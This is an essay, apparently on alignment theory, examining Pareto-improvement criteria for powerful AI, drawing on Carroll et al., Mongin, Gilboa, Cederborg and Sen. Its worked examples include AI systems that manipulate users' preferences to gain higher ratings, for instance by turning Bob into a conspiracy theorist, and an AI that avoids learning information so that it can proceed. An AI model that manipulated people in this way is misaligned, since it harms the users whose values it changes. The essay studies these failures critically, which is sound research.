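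In both cases people can observe the baseline. Alice can close the map and pick a route herself, and the roads will be the same. But the baseline can shift with long use. If she follows the map for ten years and loses her sense of direction, the measured uplift grows because she has become worse at finding her own way. A powerful AI may change people's circumstances as well as their skills, and nobody can switch off an economy full of AI systems to find out what the worker would have earned without them.

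## What "at least as well off" measures

Even if someone could switch off that economy for long enough to find out, earnings would show only part of how a person was faring. The translator whose income rises two-hundredfold in the year her profession disappears might be a translator of poetry who spent twenty years learning to carry a joke and its rhyme from Hungarian into English. An AI now does this better, in about a second. She can keep translating, but nobody needs her versions any more, and being needed was much of why she did it. She has a nicer flat and better doctors, but she would still go back to her old life if she could.

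An AI under a Pareto requirement needs a measure of how well off she is, written only as uᵢ in the formal definition. The three usual measures give different results for her.

| Measure | What the AI compares | Verdict on the translator |
|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | How she ranks the two lives now | Worse off |
| Informed preferences | How she would rank them if she knew more and had thought for longer | Depends on what she would learn |
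| Well-being by an outside standard | How good each life is on some general account of a good life | Better off if only comfort and health count, perhaps worse off if skilled achievement counts too |

### Preferences and well-being

If the AI goes by a person's actual preferences, it only has to know which of two lives she would rather have. It needs no theory of the good life and no scale for comparing her with anyone else. But people sometimes prefer things that are bad for them. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) gives the example of a smoker who would rather go on smoking, although stopping would be better for him on the whole, even counting the frustration it would cause him. So a change that everyone prefers may not make anyone better off. Mongin thinks the Pareto principle gets much of its appeal from a different principle, that we should choose whatever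 gives everyone more welfare. He also thinks economists long obscured the difference by defining welfare as preference.

Preferences are also hard to identify. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a system that infers what people want from what they do may conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

Informed preferences are meant to correct such mistakes. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Yudkowsky's proposal, your friend asks for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the fridge. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. Yudkowsky's version extends this to what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and had more self-knowledge and self-control.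 Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might stop wanting it after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

It is much less clear what the translator would want. She might learn that within two years she would be happily absorbed in something else, or that her translations had meant more to readers than she ever knew, which would make her mind the loss more. If extrapolation gives her more self-control, somebody has to decide whether that means acting on her love of difficult work or on her wish to rest. Arbital concedes that even terms like "know more" seem "complicated and value-laden". An AI using this measure doesn't have to compare her with other people, but it needs a view about which changes to a mind are improvements.

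Some people have no consistent ranking to extrapolate. Arbital imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could replace this person's onions with mushrooms, then pineapple, then onions again, and keep repeating the cycle, with every swap an improvement by its own test. Arbital suggests several ways to help, such as offering all three toppings at once or measuring which one the person enjoys most. These may give different answers, and measuring enjoyment replaces the person's preferences with an outside standard.

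An outside standard can badly override people's own values. One of Arbital's examples of unhelpful help is giving vegetarians pepperoni because it would taste best to them. A better standard would also count living by one's convictions, and one that included achievement would count the translator's loss. But someone has to decide how much achievement makes up for how much health. That decision requires a theory of the good, though not an interpersonal comparison, since it concerns only her life. The AI could avoid the decision by approving a change only when every item on the list stays the same or improves, but it would then have to reject most changes that trade one good thing for another, including most career changes.

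### Why davidad asks for both

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad asks for gains on two of these measures, people's own preferences and an outside standard of well-being. These match his two reasons for wanting Pareto improvements. Stakeholders have to feel good about a project, and they will judge it by their own preferences. Moral philosophy also gives us reason to care whether people's lives actually go well.

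Requiring both tests also answers an objection from Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Broome calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it starts from what individuals prefer and ends with what is good overall. He thinks one should go either from people's preferences to what should happen, as democracies do, or from people's good to the general good. With both tests, davidad can respect each of these principles without deriving one from the other.

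The drawback is that fewer changes pass. Giving the smoker free cigarettes suits his preferences but harms his health, so it fails the well-being test. Taking his cigarettes away fails because it goes against his preferences. The AI must therefore leave his smoking at its baseline level unless it can find a way to change his habits that he welcomes.

The effect compounds as the number of people grows. Suppose that a typical project has a 99 per cent chance of leaving any given person no worse off on each test, and that these chances are all independent. With 100 people, the project passes one test for everybody about 37 per cent of the time, and both tests about 13 per cent of the time. Real chances aren't independent, since what people want and what is good for them often go together, so adding the second test would usually rule out fewer projects than this. It would still weaken the premise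 that enough improvements exist to be worth having.

### When the AI changes what people want

Suppose the AI spends a year persuading the translator that poetry was a waste of her time, and she ends up delighted with her new life. An AI that judged by her preferences at the end of the year would count this as a success, and changing her mind may have been much easier than finding her something worthwhile to do.

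Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which a person's ratings depend on their state of mind, including their beliefs and moods as well as their preferences. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he is or returns him to that state. Each version of Bob has an opinion about both actions:

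| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI acts three times and scores each step by what Bob values at that step. Doing nothing scores 10 each time, or 30 in total. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 from the original Bob and then 100 twice from the new one, or 100 in total, so the AI shows him the theories. With only two steps it would leave him alone, because doing nothing would total 20 and showing him the theories would total 0.

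Carroll and colleagues compare this way of scoring to recommender systems that maximise engagement over time. Chatbots are usually trained on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to scoring everything by Bob's final preferences and makes conversion worthwhile even sooner. Scoring everything by his initial preferences protects him here, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him that way and draw him back if he stops being one. It can also make people miserable. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one.

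An AI that adds up the ratings of a person's different selves as it goes can end up influencing the person even when both the original and the influenced self would rather it did nothing. In another example, the original person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced person rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Because the influenced person rates both options higher, the AI will influence the person to get the higher ratings later.

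Carroll and colleagues propose an objective called ParetoUD, which treats the versions of a person much as a Pareto requirement treats different people. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".) A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable state of mind θ.

Here π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing, and EU_θ is the total rating that the person in state θ would expect to give the whole course of events. A state is reachable if the AI could bring it about or let it happen under some policy. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks an efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person and no worse for the rest.

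Over three steps, Bob as he is rates inaction at 30, and each showing of a conspiracy theory lowers his rating by 110. Every policy that includes a showing therefore fails the test, so the AI does nothing. Bob the conspiracy theorist would rate inaction at −300, but it still passes because it is the baseline. The test does not compare the two Bobs' ratings with each other.

This seems the right result for Bob, but the same ratings can occur in a case where it seems wrong. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she would hate now and be glad of once she had some energy. If her ratings match Bob's, ParetoUD requires the trainer to leave her there. Carroll and colleagues argue that no rule based on the ratings alone can treat Bob and Diana differently, although many people would want it to. To treat them differently, an AI needs some account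 of which influences on a person are legitimate.

Their main finding about ParetoUD is that it is very cautious. In many settings, they say, inaction may be the only policy that passes. In four of the five worked examples where they compare objectives, ParetoUD keeps the AI to its default behaviour. They suggest that when only inaction passes, the builders should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

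In the fifth example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI can get him to drink two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. ParetoUD permits this, since every version of Charlie thinks it better that he drinks more. But it arguably makes him worse off. His rating of his own situation as he lives it falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries a good deal and still misses his target. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

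ParetoUD can also leave the AI to choose between options that both pass its test. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. Encouraging either career passes the test, but the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better. Maya and Tom had the same problem, except that here the disagreement is between one person's possible selves. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a rule for dividing gains fairly among the selves might help.

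The caution could paralyse a very powerful AI. The more persuasive the AI is, the more versions of a person it could create, and each version gets a veto. A superintelligence could probably turn Bob into someone who loathes clean water. If this version of him counts, the AI isn't allowed to clean Bob's water, even if it doesn't intend to persuade him of anything. Excluding the versions that only brainwashing could produce would solve this, but that again requires an account of legitimate influence.

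### A thousand better prospects and one death

So far the AI has known what its actions would lead to. Now suppose that adding a chemical to a town's water would give each of its 1,000 residents ten more years of life, except that one of them will have a fatal reaction on the first day. Nobody knows who. Without the chemical, everyone has 40 years left. Each resident's expected gain is

0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 40 = 9.95 years.

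This is a Pareto improvement by a wide margin if we judge it ex ante, by people's prospects, but not if we judge it ex post, by results, because someone loses 40 years.

The case for judging ex ante is that all 1,000 residents could reasonably ask for the chemical. An AI that refused would leave them all with worse prospects in order to protect them. People who drive to a restaurant accept a small risk of death for much less than ten years of life. And as the malaria example showed, an AI that had to guarantee results for each person could do almost nothing.

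The ex ante test doesn't require comparing people either, because each resident weighs their own possible gain against their own possible death. But the AI needs more than a ranking of outcomes. It has to know how bad dying now would be compared with how good ten more years would be. It can leave that judgment to the residents by using their attitudes to risk. If it uses an outside standard of well-being instead, it needs a theory of the good that measures how much better one outcome is than another.

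On the other hand, people care about their prospects mainly because they care about how their lives will go. The AI already knows that 999 of these people will live longer and one will have a much shorter life, and is only unsure which person that will be.

Suppose a blood test could identify the person the chemical would harm. If it identified Ana, her prospects would be terrible and the ex ante test would forbid the chemical. The same would be true if it identified Ben or anyone else. The AI can therefore predict that any result would require it to stop, yet it may go ahead if it doesn't run the blood test. An AI designed to deliver the benefits would have a reason to avoid finding out. One could require it to use any information it could easily get, but the more capable the AI, the more information that would include, and the closer its ex ante test would come to the ex post test.

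The ex ante test also agrees suspiciously well with simple addition. The town as a whole gains 999 × 10 − 40 = 9,950 years, or 9.95 per person, which is exactly each resident's expected gain. The two methods always agree in this way when everyone faces the same risks. Critics may feel that the AI has let 999 people's gains outweigh one person's death after all. A defender can reply that the methods give different results once Ana is known to be the person who will die, because the chemical would still pass by addition but would fail the ex ante test.

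People who give extra weight to the worst off must also choose whether to apply it to prospects or to results. Maya and Tom both preferred tossing a coin between (10, 1) and (1, 10) to getting 4 each. Someone who applies the extra weight to their prospects will approve of the toss. If it is applied to results instead, they may choose 4 each, because the toss is sure to leave one person with 1, but they would then be rejecting a change that both Maya and Tom wanted. Giving extra weight to the worst off does involve comparing people, because it depends on who is worse off than whom.

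### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Everyone in the town accepted the same odds, but when people disagree about the odds, they can all expect to gain from something that cannot benefit them all.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, and they swap. In the second, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now. Ann thinks the chance is two in three and Bill thinks it is one in three, so each expects to turn $1 into about $1.33. The two trades are mathematically identical, and both are Pareto improvements ex ante. But unlike Alice and Bob, who can both be right about what they like, Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil.

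Mongin calls agreement like Ann and Bill's "spurious unanimity". His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want the bridge because they expect an influx of foreign goods and ideas to end the old way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to leave the old way of life intact and add only a little convenience. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an international agency no reason to pay for the bridge, since people's reasons for wanting it conflict. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, illustrates the idea with two confident sides that agree to go to war.

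Gilboa and colleagues would allow some deals between people with different beliefs. Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90 per cent but can't afford the risk. Barry, an investor, puts it at only 30 per cent, but still provides the $1 million in return for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still want to go ahead if they agreed on any chance of success above one in six.

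Their test, no-betting Pareto dominance, therefore has two parts. Everyone affected by the change must prefer it, given their own beliefs. There must also be at least one belief that they could all share and still all prefer the change. Agnes and Barry's case passes the test, and Ann and Bill's fails. The second part is practical for an AI to check because it requires knowing what people want but not what they believe.

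Now apply this to an AI project with two groups of backers. The cautious group thinks that being ahead will let the project slow down, make its systems safe and share control of them. The ambitious group thinks that being ahead will let its own side win. Suppose the project will end in either sharing or domination, and give the outcomes these values:

| | Sharing | Domination | No project | Believed chance of sharing | Expected value of the project |
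|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious backers | 10 | 0 | 5 | 80% | 8 |
| Ambitious backers | 0 | 10 | 5 | 20% | 8 |

Both groups expect 8 from the project and 5 without it, so the project passes an ex ante Pareto test. But if both held the same belief about the chance of sharing, the cautious group would expect to gain only if that chance was above 50 per cent, and the ambitious group only if it was below. The project fails the no-betting test because no single belief would lead both groups to expect a gain.

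Such a coalition is also fragile, because the backers can work together only while the two sides disagree about where the project is heading. Once they agree on the odds, at least one side has no reason to stay.

The project would pass if it also produced medicines worth 2 to each group whatever the outcome, because both groups would then gain under any shared belief between 30 and 70 per cent. It would still fail stricter tests. One alternative that Gilboa and colleagues discuss requires each person to gain under everybody's beliefs, and under the ambitious group's beliefs the cautious group gets only 4. Mongin considers a rule under which unanimity counts only if people agree about both the probabilities and the values, and these groups disagree about both.

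None of this protects people from a mistake they all make. If every backer thinks a project is 99 per cent safe and the true figure is 50 per cent, their shared belief is enough for the project to pass the no-betting test. In a later article, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may also be too narrow for people who don't assign definite probabilities, which probably includes most people who think about superintelligence.

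An AI might also know better than everyone it serves. Mongin shows how this can happen even when people agree about the odds. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, since the other ball is probably black. Someone who has drawn a black ball will say even, for the same reason. If both say odd, the observer can infer from their answers that both drew white. The total is then two, which is even, so the observer should reject their unanimous opinion.

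An AI that hears from millions of people will often be in the observer's position. If it judges their prospects by their own beliefs, it may carry out a plan that it knows will disappoint them all, and if it judges by its own, it may impose a plan that they all expect to harm them. It could tell them what it has worked out and ask again. That would solve the problem in the urn example, but on harder questions people might reasonably not believe it.

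Different beliefs also undermine Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of people's utilities from the Pareto principle but assumes that they agree on probabilities. Mongin reports that when people differ in both their probabilities and their values, no social ranking can generally satisfy both expected utility theory and the Pareto principle. Under the weaker form of the principle, he finds an exception for rankings that copy one person's probabilities or values.

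*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that a machine with several principals, the people it acts for, is generally not Pareto efficient by their own expectations if it gives each of them a fixed weight. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) explains that an efficient machine has to shift weight over time towards whoever better predicts what it observes. Suppose the cautious and ambitious backers start with equal weights, and the machine observes something that the cautious group thought 80 per cent likely and the ambitious group 20 per cent. The weights become four to one in the cautious group's favour, and sixteen to one after another such observation.

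Both groups would agree to this in advance because each expects to be right. In effect, each is betting its influence over the AI on its own predictions. An AI told to make ex ante improvements until none remained would arrange such bets among everyone it served, and the people who turned out to be wrong about the future would have very little say in it.

### Who "each person" is

Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that even when everybody agrees about the facts, a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that someone can believe something about the morning star and deny it about the evening star, although both are Venus. Similarly, each resident of the town has one chance in a thousand of a fatal reaction when we identify residents by name. But one of them is also "the person who will have the fatal reaction",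 and under that description the prospect is certain death. Changing the description therefore reverses the ex ante test's verdict on the chemical, although the people and the evidence are the same. Mahtani concludes that without limits on acceptable descriptions, the ex ante idea of a Pareto improvement is ill defined and gives inconsistent results.

The second description is easier to dismiss than some others, because it refers to the very thing that nobody knows. Suppose instead that the AI has the town's medical records with the names removed, and they show that patient 417 carries the gene that causes the reaction. Everyone's prospects are good if we identify people by name, but if we identify them by record number, patient 417 is sure to die. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that almost every choice of policy involves many rival sets of descriptions like these.

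That paper favours counting a policy as better for everyone only if it is better under every acceptable set of descriptions. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that this would rule out lotteries as a fair way of allocating things. Described by name, Maya and Tom each expect 5.5 from their coin toss, which is better than a certain 4. But if we may also describe them as the winner and the loser, the loser gets 1 instead of 4, so the toss no longer counts as an improvement.

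The choice of which descriptions to allow affects what the AI may do. If only names are allowed, the AI may add the chemical to the water until somebody matches record 417 to a name. Yet making this choice doesn't involve comparing one resident's interests with another's, and a theory of the good life wouldn't help with it.

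## Preferences about other people and the claim that no improvement exists

So far, Maya and Tom have each cared only about their own life. Real people also care how others live and who holds power. If these other-regarding preferences count when the AI checks whether a change makes anyone worse off, one person can object to a change that affects only somebody else's life. Thomas Cederborg, who replied to davidad's clarification of the random dictator rule, thinks that two such people are enough to rule out everything a powerful AI could do.

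### Bob, Dave and the unethical AI

Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, puts the claim in general terms: once enough people are counted, at least one of them will be worse off whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing. In online exchanges about davidad's proposal, Cederborg supports it with a story about Bob, who believes that heretics deserve punishment, and Dave, who is a heretic. The argument runs:

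1. A powerful AI either punishes Dave or leaves him unpunished.
2. Dave would rather have no superintelligence than be punished by one.
3. Bob thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. He would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one determine the fate of the world, whatever else he gets.
4. Any superintelligence determines the fate of the world, even if it does nothing.
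5. An outcome is a Pareto improvement only if neither Bob nor Dave ranks it below a world without superintelligence.
6. Therefore no outcome with a superintelligence is a Pareto improvement.

The conclusion follows from the premises. It also contradicts the earlier assumption that an AI can always satisfy the filter by doing nothing. Doing nothing was supposed to leave everyone at the baseline, but Bob considers an idle superintelligence worse than having no superintelligence.

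davidad's second test, the outside standard of well-being, does not help. Since a change has to pass both tests, Bob can still block it on the first. An AI that used only the outside standard could ignore him, because he would be healthy and rich, but it would no longer be asking whether people are better off by their own lights.

A commenter who debated this with Cederborg at length proposed several ways to avoid the conclusion, some of which concern the first and fourth premises. The people bargaining over the AI's goals could create an AI that is unable to punish Dave and so has no duty to. Or they could create many AIs of roughly human ability, each of which improves the world without ruling it. Cederborg answers that, for Bob, building a successor that cannot punish is the same as not punishing, and that releasing many smaller AIs is itself a decision about the fate of the world. Bob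 may well think so, but these answers make the fourth premise depend on how Bob classifies things, and a slightly less exacting Bob would accept the smaller AIs.

Most objections concern the third premise. Heretics already go unpunished and fanatics already trade with them, so objectors ask why Bob would mind an AI that leaves things as they are. Cederborg replies that duties depend on power. A trained firefighter who reaches a burning house has obligations that other people lack, and many of us would think very badly of someone who saw a serious crime and could have safely called the police but didn't. Bob thinks the AI, like the firefighter, has a duty to act because it has the power to.

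The commenter also suspected that Bob's preference was only instrumental, because Bob would have no objection if there were no heretics. That doesn't follow, because someone can want murderers brought to justice for its own sake, even though the wish would apply to no one in a world without murder.

Cederborg says nobody could pay Bob to change his mind, because a single failure settles Bob's view of the AI, much as a murderer remains a murderer however much he later gives to charity. This is psychologically plausible for some people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how fanatical movements could shape the future, observes that fanatics' sacred values often preclude compromise. A commenter on the essay contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who merely want power and would in principle be open to moral trade.

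Another hope is that Bob would give up his view if he knew more and thought for longer. He might learn that his religion is false and stop caring about heresy. The commenter put the chance that these beliefs would disappear under reflection at about 20 per cent. Cederborg points out that, for this to work, reflection has to change everyone like Bob, and that new facts need not alter a basic value. Althaus, in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, finds it plausible that some fanatics would regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and would use AI to make reality fit those beliefs. Designers could build a reflection process that always produces a harmless Bob, but they would then be rewriting his values and asking the new Bob for consent.

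The fifth premise depends on the baseline. The commenter eventually agreed that the argument is correct for davidad's baseline, and proposed a different one, in which the AI exists but does nothing. With that baseline, Bob can't object that a proposal involves an unethical AI, since the baseline already contains it. Cederborg then introduced Bob2, who agrees with Bob except that he doesn't consider a machine that never acts to be an agent. For Bob2, an unethical ruler appears only when the machine acts, so he can still object. The commenter found Bob2 less convincing than Bob, and people like Bob2 do seem rarer. But no baseline is bad enough to remove the difficulty. Even if everyone were burning in hell, two fanatics could block any relief if each regarded relief for heretics as a loss and everyone was a heretic to at least one of them.

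The argument works if people like Bob exist and their preferences count in full. It fails for someone who would accept the AI if offered enough in return, as the fanatic in the commenter's simplest example would.

### Eleven cakes for the fanatic

Nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and a machine can make twenty more. Each heretic cares only about their own cake and about not being tortured. The fanatic values his own cake, enjoys the heretics' torture, and dislikes each cake they receive as much as he likes one of his own.

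Torture is ruled out because it makes the heretics worse off. Giving everyone two new cakes would also fail, since the fanatic would gain 2 and lose 18. But everyone is better off if the fanatic gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one. Each heretic gains 1, and the fanatic gains 11 from his own cakes and loses 9 out of spite, for a net gain of 2.

The fanatic also gets more than half of the new cake because of his spite. Suppose he subtracted w for each cake that went to someone else. He would need at least w/(1 + w) of the new cake to avoid being worse off. With w = 1 that is half, and with w = 19 it is nineteen cakes out of twenty, which leaves one for all nine heretics. He therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much he hates them. Maya and Tom could exaggerate only the size of their gains, which didn't affect which changes passed the Pareto test, but the fanatic can exaggerate a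 loss, which does. Cederborg expects something similar if designers leave out only the people nobody can satisfy. Those who can just barely be bribed would then dominate the outcome, and they might ask for control over how other people live instead of cake.

If there is a second fanatic of the same kind, no distribution of cake is an improvement, even if the machine can make a million cakes. Each fanatic counts their own cakes and subtracts one for every cake that goes to anyone else, so each needs at least half of the total to avoid being worse off. Both can have half only if the heretics get nothing, and then both are exactly as well off as before, whether they get ten cakes each or none.

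### When can everyone gain?

The commenter had no formal statement of when improvements survive spite, but one is easy to derive. Suppose there are n people, and let xᵢ be the change in person i's goods. Everyone subtracts w times the sum of the others' gains:

uᵢ = xᵢ − w × (sum of xⱼ for everyone else).

If everyone gains the same amount g, then each person's utility changes by g × [1 − w(n − 1)]. This is positive only when

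w < 1/(n − 1).

To see what happens above that threshold, add up everybody's uᵢ. Each person's goods appear once with a plus sign and n − 1 times multiplied by −w, so if X is the total change in goods,

sum of the uᵢ = X × [1 − w(n − 1)].

In a Pareto improvement, no uᵢ is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum must be positive. If w is above 1/(n − 1), the bracket is negative, and X has to be negative too. The only possible improvements reduce the total amount of goods, for instance by burning one of everybody's cakes. At exactly 1/(n − 1) the sum is always zero and no change in goods is an improvement. (Adding the uᵢ doesn't smuggle in an interpersonal comparison here, because it only tests whether they can all be zero or more.)

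With eight billion people the threshold is about one eight-billionth, which sounds as if the slightest ill will would be fatal. But w applies to each other person separately. Someone at the threshold dislikes everyone else getting a cake exactly as much as they like getting one themselves. That is a strong dislike, and it comes out more clearly if people care about the average gain of the others instead of the sum:

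uᵢ = xᵢ − w × (average of xⱼ for everyone else).

Now equal gains help everyone as long as w is below 1, whatever the size of the population. Person i is no worse off if they gain at least w times as much as the others gain on average. So when w is 0.5, an AI can make everyone better off, but it can't let anyone gain less than half of the others' average gain. A moderate concern for rank therefore rules out some very unequal improvements that a Pareto test that looks only at goods would allow.

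If people's weights differ, whether an improvement exists in a large population depends roughly on the average weight. Suppose one person in ten has a weight of 5 and the rest have 0.3. The average is 0.77, so improvements exist, but the competitive tenth must receive at least half of the total gain.

### One objector in eight billion

These formulas assume that everybody has a price. Bob doesn't, and he only has to exist once. If each person independently has one chance in a billion of objecting unconditionally to anything a powerful AI might do, the chance that none of eight billion people objects is

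(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8 × 10⁹) ≈ e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.03 per cent.

For an even chance of having no objectors, they would have to be rarer than one in eleven billion.

The assumption of independence makes a large difference. If objectors appeared only in sects of eighty, one objector per billion people would mean an average of a tenth of a sect worldwide, and the chance of having none would be about 90 per cent. Cederborg expects isolated cases because Bob's morality combines common attitudes: that bad people deserve punishment, that power brings duties, and that it matters a great deal who is in charge. People in many places could arrive at this combination without any contact with each other. That seems right, and it would be rash to build a system on the hope that no such person exists.

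### How common are spite and concern for rank?

To show that hostile preferences are not unusual, the commenter quoted two survey figures from *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark personality traits. The essay takes them from a dataset of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. In that sample, 16.7 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and 21.1 per cent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked would receive two.

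Someone who gives the second answer, accepting one punch so that an enemy gets two, must put a weight w of at least one half on the enemy's loss. But that weight applies to a single disliked person, whereas the threshold of 1/(n − 1) applies to everyone else in the world. "Some people" in the first question might also mean the respondent's abuser or a war criminal. *What is malevolence?* cautions that these are single items from a scale built to measure a general dark factor, and that perhaps 4 per cent of the answers were insincere, though it says more people probably hide such wishes than invent them. It also cites a German household survey in which about 12 per cent of people in 2021 agreed that they take revenge when seriously wronged.

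A third survey found views closer to Bob's. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that, among 1,084 people, between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three of these answers: that if hell didn't exist we should create it to punish evil people forever, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. Requiring all three answers excludes most people who were clicking at random. But agreeing with a statement in an online survey is very different from turning down a cure for your own child's illness because heretics would get it too. The survey makes it likely that Bob's view of punishment is common, but it doesn't measure how many people would refuse every offer that also helped those they want punished.

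Concern for rank is much more widespread. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health, who chose between two imaginary worlds. They could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both worlds. About half chose the first, giving up half their possible income to be ahead. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about holidays, so the weight people put on rank depends on what they are comparing.

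Under the formula that uses averages, people who chose the lower income must have a weight above 0.29 (from 50 − 25w > 100 − 200w), and the others must have a weight below that. Many who chose the lower income could still benefit from equal growth, since only a weight of 1 or more would rule that out. The answers don't show how many of them have a weight that high. The question was also hypothetical, so people may have answered quickly and without picturing the life they were turning down.

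In an experiment that Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald published in 2001, participants received unequal sums of real money, partly through arbitrary gifts, and could then pay to destroy other people's money anonymously. Most did, at prices up to a quarter of the amount destroyed. A person who pays 25 pence to destroy someone else's pound puts a weight of at least 0.25 on reducing that person's money. But the unfair gifts probably provoked some of the destruction, and people may behave differently towards neighbours they will meet again.

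Markey-Towler (2017), in *Economics Cannot Isolate Itself from Political Theory*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the literature on relative position. If people care only about their own goods divided by the average, nobody's ratio can rise unless somebody else's falls, because the ratios of n people always add up to n. No change in the distribution of goods is then a Pareto improvement. The arithmetic is right, but Markey-Towler treats purely relative concern as an empirical fact. The Harvard answers don't support that, because about half of the respondents preferred the higher income even though it left them with less than others. People also seem to care about being well fed and free of pain, whatever their neighbours have.

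The evidence on status is therefore a problem for very unequal improvements, but not for improvement in general. Unconditional objections are far rarer, but under a Pareto requirement a single one is enough to rule out a change.

### The prude and the book

Giving every person a sphere in which only their own preferences count might protect Dave, and davidad's interest in boundaries suggests a similar approach. But in 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a very small protected sphere can conflict with the Pareto principle.

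Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would prefer that Prude had to read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

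Suppose each person's preference determines how his reading the book ranks against nobody reading it. Then "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads", because Prude prefers it, and "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads", because Lewd prefers it. But both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome the AI chooses, another ranks above it.

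The general theorem says that no method of ranking outcomes can avoid such cycles while meeting three conditions:

1. It works for any preferences that people might have.
2. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks the first higher.
3. At least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes that they alone decide between.

To prove this, suppose first that one person decides between a and b, another decides between c and d, and all four outcomes are different. Let the first person prefer a to b, let the second prefer c to d, and let everyone prefer b to c and d to a. These preferences are consistent because the first person can rank the outcomes d, a, b, c and the second can rank them b, c, d, a. But a must rank above b, b above c, c above d, and d above a, which is a cycle. If the two pairs share one outcome, the book example gives the cycle. If the pairs are identical, there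 is a contradiction whenever the two people disagree.

Suppose an AI is told both to respect people's spheres and to make every Pareto improvement. Lewd is reading the book. The AI notices that both men would prefer Prude to be reading it, so it hands the book to Prude. Prude exercises his right not to read it and puts it down, and Lewd then exercises his right to read it and picks it up. Both men would still prefer Prude to be reading it, so the cycle repeats.

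The filter reading avoids this loop but disadvantages Lewd. If the baseline is that nobody reads the book, an AI isn't allowed even to fetch it for Lewd, because that would make Prude worse off.

Allan Gibbard and other philosophers have replied that a right includes the power to give it up. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would be happier with the contract than without it. An AI could suggest the deal without forcing it on anyone. Sen objected that someone would have to check that Prude was really reading and not just turning the pages. An AI could probably do that, but constant surveillance of what people read would itself intrude on their liberty. Contracts don't help with Bob, because there is nothing he would accept in exchange.

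Sen concluded that even mild liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle. The conflict arises only when people have preferences about one another's private choices. Sen thought that liberty might ultimately depend on people learning to respect those choices. An AI can't wait for people to learn this, so its designers might try leaving some preferences about other people out of the test for a Pareto improvement.

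### Leaving some preferences out

Each of the following repairs excludes or limits certain preferences, and someone has to make a moral judgment about which ones before applying the Pareto test.

| Proposal | What the AI leaves out | The judgment behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ronald Dworkin | Preferences about what other people get | Nobody's share should depend on whether others approve of them |
| John Harsanyi | Sadism, envy, resentment and malice | Goodwill towards people doesn't include helping them to hurt others |
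| Vanessa Kosoy | Concern with others' experiences, when setting each person's fallback | What I am owed depends on my own experiences, not on yours |
| Cederborg | Preferences about a person that the person hasn't had a say over | Each person should have special influence over how an AI wants to treat them |

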